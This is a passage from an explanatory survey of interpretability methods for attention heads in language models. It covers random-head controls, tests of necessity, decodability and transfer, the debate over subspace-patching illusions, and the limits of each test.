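If dozens of heads read the names, removing one will change little, however closely it attends to the names. The correlation of 0.01 may therefore be low partly because ablating a single head can detect little. The 0.73 is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 overlapping blocks of layers. The study covers one architecture and uses synthetic questions, so the figures may not apply to models that generate text.

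### Comparing with random heads

A control group of random heads can show whether an effect is specific to the chosen heads. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied models that take images as well as text and found that one random group isn't enough. Researchers look for "visual heads" in these models by ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the part of the image that a question is about.

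Kadir and Sonntag tried 12 versions of this ranking on Qwen3-VL 8B. When they ranked heads on two halves of the same data, at least 96 of the top 100 were the same. When they measured attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt, a median of only 49 stayed in the top 100, so whether a head counts as a "visual head" can depend on the version used.

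They then tested each set of 100 heads in two ways. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one region of the image:

steering score = P(correct answer, steered to the right region) − P(correct answer, steered to a wrong region)

No chosen set of heads did better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. One chosen set scored 0.148, while the matching random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with just one of them could have made the chosen heads look excellent or useless. Two earlier studies of visual heads had each used a single random set.

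The number of random sets also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

R is the number of random sets, and b is the number that score at least as high as the chosen heads. With one random set, p can't be lower than 0.5, even if the chosen heads score higher than that set. With 20 sets the minimum is 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004.

The other test stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. Masking two of the sets this way lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while masking 250 random sets made almost no difference on average. Masking the 100 heads that attended most to images also had no effect, so heavy attention to the image again did not indicate that the model needed a head.

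The negative result for steering may depend on how strong the steering was. Kadir and Sonntag used the very strong setting from earlier work, but in a small trial with weaker steering, some of the chosen sets appeared to beat random ones. They ran the full comparison of 12 rankings on only one model.

### Four tests of a head's role

Even with good controls, "the model needs this head" is a weaker claim than "this head tells the model to add". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often run together:

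1. **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
2. **Decodability:** a probe can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets.
3. **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the output to a prompt that asks for something else makes the model perform the original task.

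Quirke applied these methods to heads in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The clearest example is L0H0 in Qwen, the leading head of the five that mattered most for adding and subtracting times. Removing all five lowered the log-probability of the right answer to such questions by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other kind of question. Restoring L0H0's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, and a probe could read information about the task from the head.

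Quirke then patched L0H0's output from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as probable. Patching in the output from another subtraction question had a similar effect, raising the log-probability of that question's answer by 1.338 nats, so the head was carrying something broader about the source prompt than the instruction to add. The first result alone would have suggested that it carried only that instruction. Carrying broader information is plausible for a head in the first layer, which receives only tokens and positions.

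Other heads that passed the first three tests also failed the fourth:

| Model | Questions | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama 3 8B | Digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | Comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | Comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
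| Mistral 7B | Dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

The transfer test may be unable to detect an instruction even when there is one, so Quirke checked it with two positive controls. In the first, adding a known function vector to prompts that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, and the prompts in the head experiments also specified a different task.

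For the second control, Quirke trained small transformers to add and subtract. In one of the three runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change. The signal was in the residual stream rather than in a single head's output.

Neither control shows that the test would find a portable instruction in a real model's heads, so Quirke doesn't conclude that no such instruction exists. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type. The results for individual heads lack complete error estimates.

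A label can still be correct if its head fails the fourth test. For example, a name mover's output should carry "Mary" to another prompt, not a general instruction to copy names. The test matters for labels that describe a head as selecting an operation. Something similar has worked in the task with swapped boxes, where copying an attention pattern from one text to another moved a pointer.

### The dispute over patching one direction

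Instead of patching a head's whole output, researchers can change an activation along one direction and leave the rest alone. If the answer changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the relevant information in that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can go wrong, using a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x and has three hidden units:

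h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The unit h₁ is not connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but is always zero.

If we run the network with x = 1 and patch in activations from a run with x = 5, but only along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network never uses this mixture to store the number, although the patch makes it appear to. The output changes because h₁, which has no effect on it, differs between the runs, and patching along the mixture turns that difference into activity in h₂, which is normally inactive.

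Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes the position of the two names. Patching along the direction they found lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream after the same layer lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference, and still lowered it by 127.5% after the same removal.

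In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such cases are common but object to calling them illusions. They argue that h₃ would also fail the removal test, even though it plainly carries the number. Removing the part of h₃'s direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

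This depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the gap larger. The misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the removal test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the logit difference can be trivial in practice. If the probability of one of two names falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a consistent shift of about half the logit difference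 is substantial for a single component.

Both groups found the information in the residual stream after layer 8 and very little of it in the MLP. To guard against a misleading result from patching one direction, a researcher can also patch the whole component. If that has no effect, the successful patch along one direction needs some other explanation. The risk is greatest in MLPs, because GPT-2 small's MLP layers compress 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. A head expands 64 numbers into 768, so it need not lose any dimensions.

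Testing heads one at a time can also miss information they hold jointly. Wu and colleagues searched each head in layer 8 for a direction that carried the names' positions, but no single head was enough to change the answer. Even together, L8H6 and L8H10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, succeeded less than 20% of the time. Leaving either of them out of the full set reduced success more than leaving out any other head, which fits their label.

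### An objection to naming heads at all

Cho and colleagues object to the practice of naming heads. They call the growing list of head types an "excessively crude" way to organise heads. A list doesn't show how heads relate to each other or how one type developed from another.

Besides giving each head several labels, they propose describing it by its position in a continuous space. They concatenate the strongest pair of query and key directions in the head's QK matrix into one vector. Heads that match similar things should then lie close together, and a head could lie between two named types without belonging to either.

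Cho and colleagues tested this on all 130,816 pairs of heads in Llama 3.2 1B. Heads that were closer together had more similar attention patterns, but the correlation was weak. They suggest that heads in different layers may be hard to compare because the layers represent information differently. The vectors also leave out the OV circuit, so an induction head and an anti-induction head could be close together. For now, a head's position in this space predicts much less about it than a well-tested name does.

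### What each test can support

| Test | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Where the head attends | Strong attention may have little effect, and the pattern doesn't show what the head writes |
| Ablation | The model needs the head on the tested text | Self-repair can hide the effect, and a harsh replacement can exaggerate it |
| Direct logit attribution | Which tokens the head directly makes more or less likely | It misses effects through later components |
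| Probe | The head's output contains the information | The model may not use that information |
| Same-prompt repair | Where in the text the model needs the head's output | It restores the whole output, so it doesn't show which part matters |
| Patching from another prompt | The output carries something that differs between the prompts | It may move general context instead of the proposed information |
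| Path patching | Which later component receives the effect | The result may hold only for the chosen prompts and paths |
| Patching along one direction | A change in that direction can alter the answer | It may activate a route that the model doesn't normally use |
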